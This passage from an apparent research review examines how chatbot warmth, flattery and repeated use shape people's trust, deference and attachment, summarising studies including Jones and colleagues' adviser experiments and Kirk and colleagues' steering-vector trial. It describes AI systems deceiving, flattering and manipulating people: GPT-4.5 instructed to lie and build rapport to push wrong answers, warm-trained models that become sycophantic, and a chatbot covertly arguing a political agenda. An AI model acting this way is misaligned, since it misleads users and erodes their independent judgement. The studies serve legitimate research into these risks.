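Between 38% and 44% of each group switched from approving the budget to rejecting it. Among people who had first approved it, 57% switched whether the assistant was warm or neutral. With this many people, the true difference could still be about 11 percentage points in either direction. The experiment had no group that reconsidered the budget without an assistant, so some people might have switched anyway. But fewer than 10% of those who had first rejected the budget switched to approving it, which suggests that the assistant's arguments caused much of the switching.

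Reliance clearly did not track persuasion. The plain, neutral assistant reduced confidence in the experts almost three times as much as the warm, untailored one, but led to nearly the same share of changed decisions. One likely reason is that approval is a yes-or-no choice. Losing seven more points of confidence doesn't change the choice of someone who has already decided to reject the budget or is still far from doing so.

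Greater reliance also did not always mean greater trust. People who said they knew more about AI were more likely to switch, although they rated the assistant as less honest. They may have found the arguments convincing on their merits, or overestimated their own ability to judge them.

### Whether "Great question" is a fair test of warmth

A manipulation check, which tests whether participants noticed what the experimenters had changed, showed that they clearly noticed the difference in warmth. They rated the warm assistants' answers 5.41 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral assistants' answers 4.49. But the neutral rating is above the scale's midpoint of 4, so the experiment compared assistants that seemed fairly warm with ones that seemed warmer. A cold assistant might have lost some trust.

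The check measured whether the answers were warm, friendly, kind and enthusiastic. These words mostly describe manners, while the theory of warmth and competence also covers whether someone means well. An assistant can seem enthusiastic without seeming to care what happens to the user.

The praise was also unearned. Participants mostly asked questions from the researchers' list, and someone who hears "Great question" about a question they copied has little reason to feel appreciated. The experiment is a fair test of a decorative style that many chatbots use, but not of warmth in the sense of listening to people and responding to what they feel. The researchers recommend testing empathy and responsiveness next.

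### Friendliness when people are unsure of the facts

Even decorative warmth may increase people's reliance on a chatbot when a question has a right answer they don't know. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot displayed an answer to each question, and half the answers were wrong. For some participants, the chatbot began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Everyone could search the web or ask another AI.

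When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people chose its answer were about twice as high if it was warm (*p* = .030). Someone who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of accepting the wrong answer would have about a 67% chance. Across all answers, the odds were about 1.6 times as high, but this difference could be due to chance (*p* = .077).

Yazan and colleagues emphasise the wrong answers, but the estimate for correct answers was almost as large and just missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance (*p* = .057). If warmth had a real effect, it probably made people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. Their calibration, which is how much more they follow good advice than bad, would then change little.

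Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answers elsewhere. Checking was mostly a personal habit, as 82 people consulted ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. People with more trust in chatbots checked less. The researchers treated this trust as existing before the study but measured it after the quiz, so the chatbot could have changed it. They don't report whether trust was higher after the warm version.

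### Conversational answers about health

An assistant can also seem more human because it answers conversationally. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested this with false health information and 477 participants, who thought they were helping to try out a new health assistant. Each participant sent one prompt from a prepared set. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

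People trusted the information more when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. On this account, a conversational style raises trust by removing a reason for doubt, whether or not people like the assistant.

The researchers also varied how participants could check the answer. Some had no way to check it, some saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button to verify it before continuing, and some could choose whether to click. McVerry reports that the icon alone did not reduce trust, while clicking the button did. Nearly half of those given the choice clicked it. They may already have been doubtful, so the compulsory check is better evidence that verification itself reduces trust.

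Every answer in the experiment was false, so trusting the answers less was always better. An experiment that also included accurate answers would show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling good information from bad or simply more trusting of both.

### Training a model to be warm

The experiments with emojis changed only the assistant's manner and kept its arguments or answers the same. But training a model to be warm can also change what it tells people, as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

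The researchers took real chatbot conversations and rewrote the replies to be warmer while trying to keep the content the same. The new replies had more empathy, informal language, words such as "we", and validation of what the user had expressed. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on these conversations. They define warmth as the degree to which a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions, and human raters confirmed that the retrained models seemed warmer.

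The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, because the warm models were more likely to agree with it.

The loss of accuracy seems to come from warmth, not from retraining itself. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same conversations, they did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models mostly kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests could miss the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues' 2025 preprint reports that simply instructing a model to be warm also raised errors, but less consistently. All five models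 date from 2024, and newer ones may handle the conflict between warmth and accuracy better. Ibrahim told PsyPost, in *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic makes them less factually accurate*, "I don't think the takeaway is 'warmth is bad'".

Ibrahim and colleagues scored the models' answers but did not test whether people trusted or followed them. Together with the work on flattery, their results suggest that warmth could increase trust indirectly. Training a model to be warm makes it agree with users more, and people put more trust in an assistant that agrees with them than in one that criticises them. An experiment with fixed arguments can't detect such an effect. Nobody has yet tested both steps in one experiment by letting people talk with an original model and its warm version and then measuring their trust.

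### Why one outcome can't stand in for another

The same change to an assistant can raise one outcome and leave another unchanged or lower it, so researchers cannot rely on one measure to predict the rest.

| Change to the assistant | Opinion | Impression of the replies | Trust in the assistant | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval instead of criticism, in a live conversation | People felt more in the right | Higher quality | Higher | Not measured |
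| A human label instead of an AI label | No detectable change | Higher quality | Higher | Not measured |
| Praise and emojis without tailoring, on the flood budget | Moved less | Warmer | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Praise and emojis, on factual questions | Not measured | Warmer | Not compared | More often when the answer was wrong |

If a company gives its assistant a friendlier personality and finds that it now changes opinions less, that doesn't show that the assistant has less influence over its users. They could be following its advice as often as before, as they did with the flood budget. If the company created the personality by training, the assistant may also have become more likely to agree with users' mistakes. High ratings wouldn't rule this out, because people also give high ratings to an assistant that flatters them.

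The wish to return also needs its own test. Cheng and colleagues asked about it minutes after the conversation, and only for similar questions. People may say they would use an assistant again and never do so. They may also return out of habit without becoming attached to it, and attachment takes weeks to measure. Someone who comes back for comfort after a quarrel may still ignore the assistant's advice about money.

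## Whether people follow the assistant again on a new question

Whether someone will defer to an assistant again only shows when they have a new decision to make. In four experiments, Jones and colleagues had each person talk with the same adviser several times, then recorded whether the person took its answer in the last conversation.

### Five conversations with one adviser

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The questions were harder than they looked. One asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone takes a rock out of a floating canoe and puts it in the pool (it falls). In the first experiment, students got 49% right, no better than guessing.

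The researchers chose five of these questions for each person to discuss by text with "an advisor". They warned participants that the advisor might not always be correct, but did not say that it had to argue for an assigned answer. In the first three experiments the advisor was GPT-4.5, which was allowed to lie and instructed to build rapport. It could refer to its earlier conversations with the same person.

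In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. These conversations covered two questions that the participant had confidently answered correctly and two that they had confidently answered incorrectly. In every group, the adviser agreed with the participant on two of the four, so no adviser could win people over by agreeing with them more often. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the participant's answer.

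Jones and colleagues counted how many people chose the adviser's answer to the final question. (Studies that ask for numerical answers can instead calculate how much weight a person gives to advice.) Some people would switch answers anyway because they had been guessing. The researchers estimated the chance of such a switch as (1 − *c*) ÷ 2, where *c* is the person's confidence as a fraction. This gives 40% for someone who is 20% confident and 2.5% for someone who is 95% confident.

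The table shows the share of people who chose the adviser's answer to the final question. In the third experiment, some people got a one-line hint instead of a conversation. In the fourth, some of the advisers were human.

| Experiment | Told the right answers? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
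| 2: AI conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI conversation | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3: AI conversation | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 3: AI hint | Yes | 25% | Not tested | 6% |
| 3: AI hint | No | 19% | Not tested | 16% |
| 4: AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
| 4: Human conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

### What people learned from feedback

In the first experiment, 123 psychology students learned the correct answer after every conversation. When the always-wrong adviser disagreed with them, 56% accepted its answer in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. For the always-right adviser, acceptance rose from 80% to 95%.

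On the final question, 61% of people still followed an adviser that had been wrong all four times, partly because the researchers had picked a question each person felt unsure about. Average confidence was 21%, so about 40% would have switched by chance. But with only two options, an always-wrong adviser is as useful as an always-right one, since the user can pick the other answer. Most people did not do this. Their stated trust had fallen further than their reliance, as they rated the adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the always-right one.

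Other research also suggests that people learn from feedback, but incompletely. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants initially knew nothing about their advisers and had to judge them by results. Advice raised their accuracy from 42% to 51%, less than an ideal user would have gained. People also sometimes follow an adviser after seeing it fail. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026) describes a virtual-reality study in which nearly three in five people followed a robot into danger after watching it lose its way and admit mistakes.

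### What happened without feedback

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students who were never told the right answers. Without this feedback, the adviser's record made no difference. On the final question, 89% followed the always-wrong adviser and 90% the always-right one.

The students thought the always-right adviser had said incorrect things less often than the other two advisers (3.0 versus 4.0 out of 7), but this impression did not affect whose answer they took.

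Jones and colleagues expected people to learn at least a little without feedback, because earlier studies of advice had found that they could. In one, by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), people guessed the dates of historical events and then saw an adviser's guess. An adviser who dates the US constitution to 1450 is plainly unreliable, even without feedback. A choice between two answers gives fewer such clues, and a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer sound reasonable.

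Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) found that people also learn to trust advisers who confidently agree with them. This works when people are mostly right to begin with. Jones and colleagues ruled out this kind of learning in their study by fixing how often the adviser agreed. An ordinary assistant's rate of agreement isn't fixed, so users might come to defer to one that usually takes their side, even if no one checks its answers. Flattery may have a similar effect. When the AI flattered a person in its first message, the odds that it would change their answer were about 2.5 times as high. But the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so the AI may have flattered people who already seemed receptive.

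### Giving up a correct answer

The first two experiments took place at different times, so their participants could have differed. In the third, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. They also made it much harder for the adviser to change people's minds on the final question. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer to the question each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average.

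Among people who had conversations and received feedback, 67% gave up their correct answer if the adviser had always been right before, compared with 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the always-right adviser persuaded 38% and the always-wrong one 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Following an adviser that has been right four times is reasonable, but here it led two-thirds of people to drop an answer they had been almost sure of. Basing trust on an assistant's past record therefore doesn't protect people if the assistant is accurate on ordinary questions but misleading on an important one.

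The hints in this experiment were a single line stating which answer was correct, with no reasons. They persuaded 17% of people overall, compared with 42% for conversations. With feedback, a good record helped the hints too, and the researchers found no clear sign that it helped them less than it helped conversations. People may simply learn that a source tends to be right, as they might with a weather forecast, so an assistant may not need to build rapport to gain this deference.

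The people without feedback also resisted many of the false claims. In the first four conversations, when the adviser disagreed with them, they accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% if it was false. Even when they kept their own answer, they did not conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Jones and colleagues suggest they were sure enough to disagree but needed outside confirmation before thinking less of the adviser.

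### AI advisers compared with human ones

The fourth experiment used adults recruited online and a newer model, GPT-5. Of the 263 people who made decisions, 140 got advice from the AI and 123 from another participant. All got feedback, and none were told which kind of adviser they had.

Across all five conversations, people ended up choosing the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. These figures include conversations where the adviser agreed with the person from the start. In first conversations where the adviser disagreed, the gap was wider, at 83% for the AI and 50% for the human.

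On the final question, the AI's advantage over human advisers depended on its record. People followed the AI 90% of the time when all its earlier answers had been right, and 55% when two of them, or half, had been wrong. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The quality of the explanations may explain the difference. The human advisers had to defend assigned answers on subjects they often knew little about. Even when the assigned answer was correct, 35% of their conversations contained a false statement, compared with 5% for the AI. One human adviser claimed that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". People who heard a correct answer defended like this may have put it down to luck. A belief that AI knows best is unlikely to explain the difference. Nearly everyone with an AI adviser recognised it as one, but people with a human adviser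 guessed "AI" about half the time, and those who did were no more likely to follow the advice.

Nobody in these experiments earned money for being right. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that people preferred an AI's advice to a human's, but that neither kind of advice changed their behaviour when they had an incentive. That behaviour was a donation, which depends more on what people value than on who is right. Still, the result suggests that the 18-point gap may not hold for every decision.

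### Whether reliance can rise as well as fall

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in an AI adviser starts high and is lost rather than gained. In the fourth experiment, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 83% of the time in the first conversation. After the AI had given four correct answers, the rate was only 90%, an increase that could be due to chance. In the second experiment, where nobody got feedback, repeated conversations produced no consistent change.

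The evidence for the fall is stronger than the evidence against a rise. The comparison of 83% with 90% is not quite fair, because the AI usually argued for the truth in first conversations but did so only half the time in final ones. When the researchers instead compared final conversations with first conversations that had the same even split, the AI's success rose from 74% to 90%. This difference is only just distinguishable from chance, and it weakened with a different baseline.

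The third experiment also suggests that reliance can rise when it isn't already high. When people got feedback, 67% followed the always-right adviser, compared with 38% when they didn't. With roughly 50 people in each group, a gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. But the feedback also showed people that two of the answers they had felt surest of were wrong, which could have made them more willing to follow anyone's advice.

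GPT-4.5 also became less consistent over successive conversations, which could hide a rise in trust. Across all the experiments, the AI abandoned its assigned answer in 0.8% of first conversations and 9.0% of fifth ones, nearly always because the answer was false. GPT-5 never abandoned its assigned answer.

### Honest error and intent to mislead

After the last conversation, participants rated how likely it was that the adviser's incorrect statements were mistakes and how likely it was that somebody had instructed it to mislead them. The second explanation was true, since the model could answer the questions correctly when asked to.

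In the first experiment, people with the always-wrong adviser rated mistakes 5.7 out of 7 and deliberate deception 5.9, while people with the half-right adviser rated both 4.9. People had learned from feedback that the adviser was wrong, but not why.

Whether people suspect an error or dishonesty matters for what they do next. Someone who thinks an assistant made an honest mistake about a pension may correct the figure and ask again, while someone who suspects that a pension company is behind the advice has reason to stop asking. In these ratings, suspicions of error and dishonesty rose together. That doesn't support the idea, suggested by research on human speakers, that a falsehood might make a chatbot seem faulty where it would make a person seem dishonest.

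### What this does to the case for measuring later deference

The argument from repeated use assumed that one conversation can affect how much the next one changes people's views. These experiments suggest that an earlier conversation changes users' willingness to follow the assistant mainly when they learn whether it was right. If people don't check what a chatbot says about a high-speed railway, they may be about as ready to follow it next week as they were before the conversation.

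Voters seldom find out who was right, so a test with a single conversation may then underestimate the AI's influence on political questions by less than the argument suggested. It would be more worrying if that influence started high and stayed there. People often ask about things they don't know, and they may struggle to judge the answers by their results, which may arrive late or have several possible causes. For example, a failed job application is only weak evidence about the quality of the career advice behind it.

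Feedback may also help less when an assistant is right most of the time, because it can show people that the assistant is sometimes wrong without showing them when. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning problems and an optional chatbot that was secretly set to be right on some and wrong on others. Their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving feedback on each one weakened this pattern but did not remove it.

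The first three experiments by Jones and colleagues used undergraduates at one American university. The fourth used a broader sample but had no group without feedback, so the finding that people don't learn without it comes only from students. OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4.5, and newer models may be harder to catch out. All five conversations took place in one session, and in the first experiment each lasted little more than a minute, which is very different from using an assistant for months. Feedback was either complete or absent, while real users hear doubts from friends, find conflicting websites, or see half of a plan work. The questions had right answers and didn't involve political identity, so people may have given up their answers more easily than they would an opinion on immigration.

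### How a belief about accuracy carries over to another task

All the questions in those experiments were of a similar kind. In ordinary use, someone may check an assistant's work in one field and then rely on it in another. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested this with 240 American adults and a simulated assistant. The assistant was right 30% of the time when spotting grammatical errors, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures.

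People did ten rounds of each task, in random order. In every round they chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the assistant's chance of being right next time. When their estimate at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their estimate at the start of the next was about 3 points higher.

Some of this could come from people who rate everything highly. But the assistant's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted the new estimate when the analysis left out people's own last estimate. Since the order of tasks was random, this suggests that experience with one task affected estimates for the next. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That standard seems too strict, since a system's success at one task is weak evidence about its ability at another.

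Within a task, they compared people with an ideal learner who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. The learner's starting belief counts as if it came from *n* earlier answers. After the assistant's *t*-th answer, the belief should change by:

(outcome − current belief) ÷ (*n* + *t*)

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. To estimate *n*, the researchers asked people what they would believe if the next answer turned out right and if it turned out wrong. Suppose someone starts with a belief of 70%, *n* is 9, and the assistant gets its first answer wrong. The belief should fall by 0.7 ÷ 10, or 7 percentage points. People's beliefs actually changed by about half as much as the formula required, so this person's would fall by 3 to 4 points. Even with immediate and certain feedback, users were slow to learn how accurate the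 assistant was.

A 10-point increase in people's belief in the assistant's accuracy was associated with about 21% higher odds of letting it answer, while a 10-point increase in their self-confidence was associated with about 14% lower odds. Each estimate holds the other measure constant.

Together, the estimates imply a modest carry-over from one task to the next. If success at one task raised a user's belief by 40 points, their starting belief for the next would be about 12 points higher. Someone with an even chance of delegating would then delegate about 56% of the time. This rough calculation is based on associations and covers only one change of task. The carry-over could be larger after an assistant has helped with hundreds of spreadsheets, or people could learn to treat each kind of question separately.

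### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

People can also defer to an assistant by taking its answer when they would otherwise have said they didn't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. Everyone got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

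In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the AI declined 6%. In a replication with pre-recorded AI answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments added financial incentives for some participants, who earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining.

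| How the AI's answer appeared | Money at stake? | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| On request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| On request, with reminders of any payment | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request, with reminders of any payment | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
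| Automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI gave more answers but fewer correct ones, so some must have given a wrong answer from the AI when they already had, or would have reached, the right one themselves. They were also far more confident. In the experiment that asked about confidence, average confidence without payment was 76 out of 100 for people with AI and 30 for people without it.

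Having money at stake made people more careful but only slightly more likely to decline a question. In the experiment with reminders, they asked for the AI's answer on 4.5 of the six questions when money was at stake and on 5.3 when it was not. Where the answer appeared automatically, declining all six questions would have cost nothing, but the averages imply that a person with AI lost about 39 cents and a person without it about 4 cents.

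Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants did not know that the questions had been chosen to defeat the model. Newer models often answered most of them correctly, so someone used to a good assistant had reason to expect a correct answer. The experiments provide clear evidence that access to AI makes people less willing to decline, but weaker evidence that this is a failure of judgement. The researchers note that nobody has tested whether the effect is as large when the advice is usually right.

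These results also cover deference only while people had access to the AI's answers, which were available throughout the task. The researchers did not then take the answers away and ask another set of hard questions. People might have gone straight back to saying "I don't know", or they might have kept some of their new confidence and guessed more often without help. Finding out would require tests of unaided performance like those in studies lasting weeks.

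## Studies lasting weeks: attachment, skills and everyday use

People who can see an AI's answer rarely admit that they don't know, but longer studies are needed to show what happens to their own judgement over time. In several studies from 2025 and 2026, people talked with an AI repeatedly over four to eight weeks, which is long enough for an assistant's appeal to fade and for researchers to check whether users have learned anything.

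### Judging the news without help

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, followed 67 people for a month to test whether talking with an AI about the news teaches people to recognise fakes. In each of three phases, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or AI-generated. They then discussed the items with GPT-4o, which could search the web. It argued for the right answer if they had been wrong and agreed if they had been right. Finally, they judged four new items without help. The researchers had removed the items that the AI misjudged, so its advice should nearly always have been correct.

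People's accuracy rose by an average of 21% when they had the AI's help. But their unaided accuracy on new items, measured after the conversations, was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start, mainly because they got worse at spotting fakes. Their accuracy on the items they judged before each conversation did not change significantly.

Rani and colleagues warn that AI may wear away people's ability to detect misinformation, but the scores from before each conversation count against this. If people had lost the skill over the month, those scores should have fallen too. A drop only after the conversation could come from tiredness, or from people making less effort once the AI had been doing the work. All 67 people used the AI, so the study can't show how they would have done after a month of judging news alone. The results better support the more modest conclusion that a month of correct, well-argued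 explanations produced no detectable improvement.

These conversations corrected people's mistakes about particular stories, so they would have counted as a success in a test of the target belief. But people who are no better at judging the news after a month have as much reason to ask the AI as they did before.

### Setting a dose of friendliness

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the longer studies on how people feel about an assistant. The researchers varied how strongly an AI tried to form a relationship with its user. A relationship-seeking AI jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences, talks about itself and acts as if it cares how the user is doing.

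Kirk and colleagues produced such an AI by changing the model's internal workings rather than giving it written instructions. Instructions are hard to adjust by precise amounts, since nobody knows how much friendlier "very friendly" is than "friendly", and users can undo them by asking the AI to behave more like a tool. An LLM turns text into long lists of numbers, which it processes in a series of layers before producing each word. The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model whose numbers they could change directly.

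1. They collected about 16,000 examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with one that avoided a relationship.
2. From these they trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that makes the first kind of reply more likely when added to the model's own numbers at one layer. Subtracting it makes the second kind more likely.
3. They multiplied the vector by a chosen dose before adding it.

If *h* stands for the model's own numbers, *v* for the steering vector and λ for the dose, then:

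steered numbers = *h* + λ × *v*

The doses were −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and at 0 the model behaved as usual. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated conversations at different doses, and the AI seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as the dose rose, with little loss of coherence. The dose was also hard to override. When simulated users asked the AI to change its style, its relationship-seeking score moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with around 4 points for models given only written instructions.

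Higher doses made the AI more sycophantic as well as friendlier. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, though both doses are slightly outside the range used in the main trials. Ibrahim and colleagues found the same side effect when they trained models to be warm. Some of the effects described below may therefore come from the AI agreeing with people more.

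### A month of daily conversations

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk with the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a dose, a type of topic, and an AI that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. The topics were either personal, such as health and relationships, or debates about UK policy. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the final session, and dropout did not differ between the groups. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session, and 87% of them answered follow-up questions a month later.

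The table compares people who had a relationship-seeking AI (doses above 0) with people who had a relationship-avoiding one (doses below 0). All scales run from 0 to 100.

| Outcome in the four-week trial | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| The AI was engaging | +7.4 |
| The AI was likeable | +5.4 |
| The AI was helpful | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
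| Felt connected to the AI and understood by it | +10.3 |
| Acted on its advice, or wished to consult it between sessions | +2.7 |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Saw the AI as more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |

In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking AI 11 points more engaging than the more formal one. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, partly because people found the relationship-seeking AI less engaging over time and partly because they found the formal one more engaging. A developer who compared the two on first impressions would have overestimated how much people would prefer the relationship-seeking AI a month later.

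By contrast, sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and slightly faster at higher doses. Much of the rise came in the final week because people were about to lose the AI altogether, so some of it might not have appeared if the AI had stayed available. Feeling understood, another sign of attachment, declined over the weeks, especially with the relationship-seeking AI.

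Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a gap between liking something and wanting it, which addiction researchers have described in gamblers and drug users. They classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also about personal matters. But the classification depends on whether each person's ratings were rising or falling, however slightly, so many of these people may have changed very little, and the result doesn't mean that 23% were clinically dependent.

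The researchers also tested attachment through behaviour. At the end, participants could say goodbye to the AI or finish at once for the same pay, and 44% said goodbye. The odds of doing so were about twice as high as in a separate trial where people talked with the AI only once, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials. Relationship-seeking AI did not get more goodbyes overall. The coldest version also got a fair number, and 16% of the people who said goodbye to it felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

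The wish for future companionship is better evidence of a lasting change, because the researchers also asked about it before the first conversation. Relationship-seeking AI made no detectable difference a month after a single session (1.3 points). After four weeks of use, the difference was 5.8 points. So the stronger wish to return that people report minutes after one flattering conversation may not last unless more conversations follow.

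### Why a moderate dose had the largest effect

Engagement, attachment, seeing the AI as a friend and wanting AI companionship peaked at a dose of 0.5, not at the maximum of 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the idea that a robot becomes unsettling when it looks almost but not quite human. For example, a chatbot may seem considerate when it asks how someone's interview went, but if it says it lay awake worrying about the interview, the user knows that is false.

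The researchers did not test this explanation directly, but they checked that the AI remained coherent at the highest dose, so people were probably not reacting to garbled replies. Sycophancy kept rising with the dose, so it can't explain the decline by itself.

The location of the peak matters because commercial models are moving towards it. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that the typical 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as their own model at a dose of 0.28. Comparing only the coldest and warmest versions would have underestimated the effect of the models in between, which are the ones people use.

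### Reliance, health and beliefs about AI

The question about acting on the AI's advice comes closest to measuring later deference. Relationship-seeking had a small effect on it (2.7 points), only just distinguishable from chance. Topic mattered more. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher than people who discussed policy, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. This is probably partly because people can follow advice about sleep the same evening but can do little with an argument about the railways. Yet people rated the personal conversations 4.3 points less helpful than the political ones, so using helpfulness to measure reliance would have ranked the two topics in the wrong order.

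Kirk and colleagues found no benefit to psychosocial health, which covers depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing. The relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood a little more right after a conversation, but the advantage shrank over the month. By the end, the AI's estimated effect was zero on emotional health (plausible range −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations) and 0.04 on social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These ranges rule out all but a very small benefit. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

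These results compare one kind of AI with another, so they don't show how talking to an AI affects people compared with not talking to one. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes another four-week experiment, in which the research network CESifo followed more than 12,000 French adults and found that talking with a chatbot may leave people lonelier.

Using one AI for a month also changed what people believed about AI in general. Those who had used the relationship-seeking version were 4.9 points more inclined to think that AI systems are really conscious and have feelings, although most still doubted it. A single session produced no detectable change (0.9 points).

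Kirk and colleagues did not report whether people trusted AI more. They asked participants each week to discuss moral dilemmas with the AI, and to discuss giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. They plan to publish those results separately. If people with the moderately friendly AI gave more when it asked them to, that would be direct evidence that attachment makes an assistant more persuasive.

### Four weekly conversations on one topic

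The Italian project Talk2AI, reported in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), followed people's opinions from one conversation to the next. It invited 2,545 adults, of whom 814 completed all four weekly conversations and 770 remained after quality checks. Each person discussed the same topic every week (climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics). The researchers randomly assigned one of four LLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

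After each conversation, participants rated how strong their original arguments were, how much the conversation had changed their views, and how human the LLM had seemed. People who began with strong convictions mostly kept them. Yet participants often said the conversation had changed their views a good deal, with many ratings between 60 and 90 out of 100. These ratings, and those of how human the LLM seemed, also varied more from week to week than convictions did.

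People who report a change of view but stand by their arguments may have learned something without changing sides, become surer of what they already thought, or been polite about a conversation they had enjoyed. Carrillo and colleagues had no group that skipped the conversations, so they can't separate the LLMs' influence from changes that would have happened anyway.

Trust in LLMs was the best predictor of reported opinion change, and it was also associated with finding the LLM more human. This fits the earlier evidence that more trusting people are easier to persuade, but the finding is weaker than the article's title implies. People who trust LLMs may be more willing to say that one influenced them, whether or not it did. The low completion rate adds to the uncertainty, since people who disliked talking to an LLM could easily drop out.

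The project has more useful evidence that the article doesn't use. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire before every conversation, so the data could show whether trust rose or fell over four weeks. Carrillo and colleagues instead treated trust as a fixed trait, like age or education, and used it to predict the other answers. Even a clear trend would need careful interpretation, because the website encouraged people to challenge the LLM. In the first three rounds, the site offered ready-made replies, including one that told the LLM it was wrong and another that asked whether it was sure.

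### Eight weeks with a chatbot that had an agenda

In all these studies, the researchers assigned or narrowed down what people talked about. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) instead tested persuasion in conversations where the target topic had to come up on its own. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject arose. A second group had the same kind of chatbot without the covert persuasion. The third also had an ordinary chatbot, followed by one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

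Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (the same unit as the *d* values for the sleeper effect), while the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

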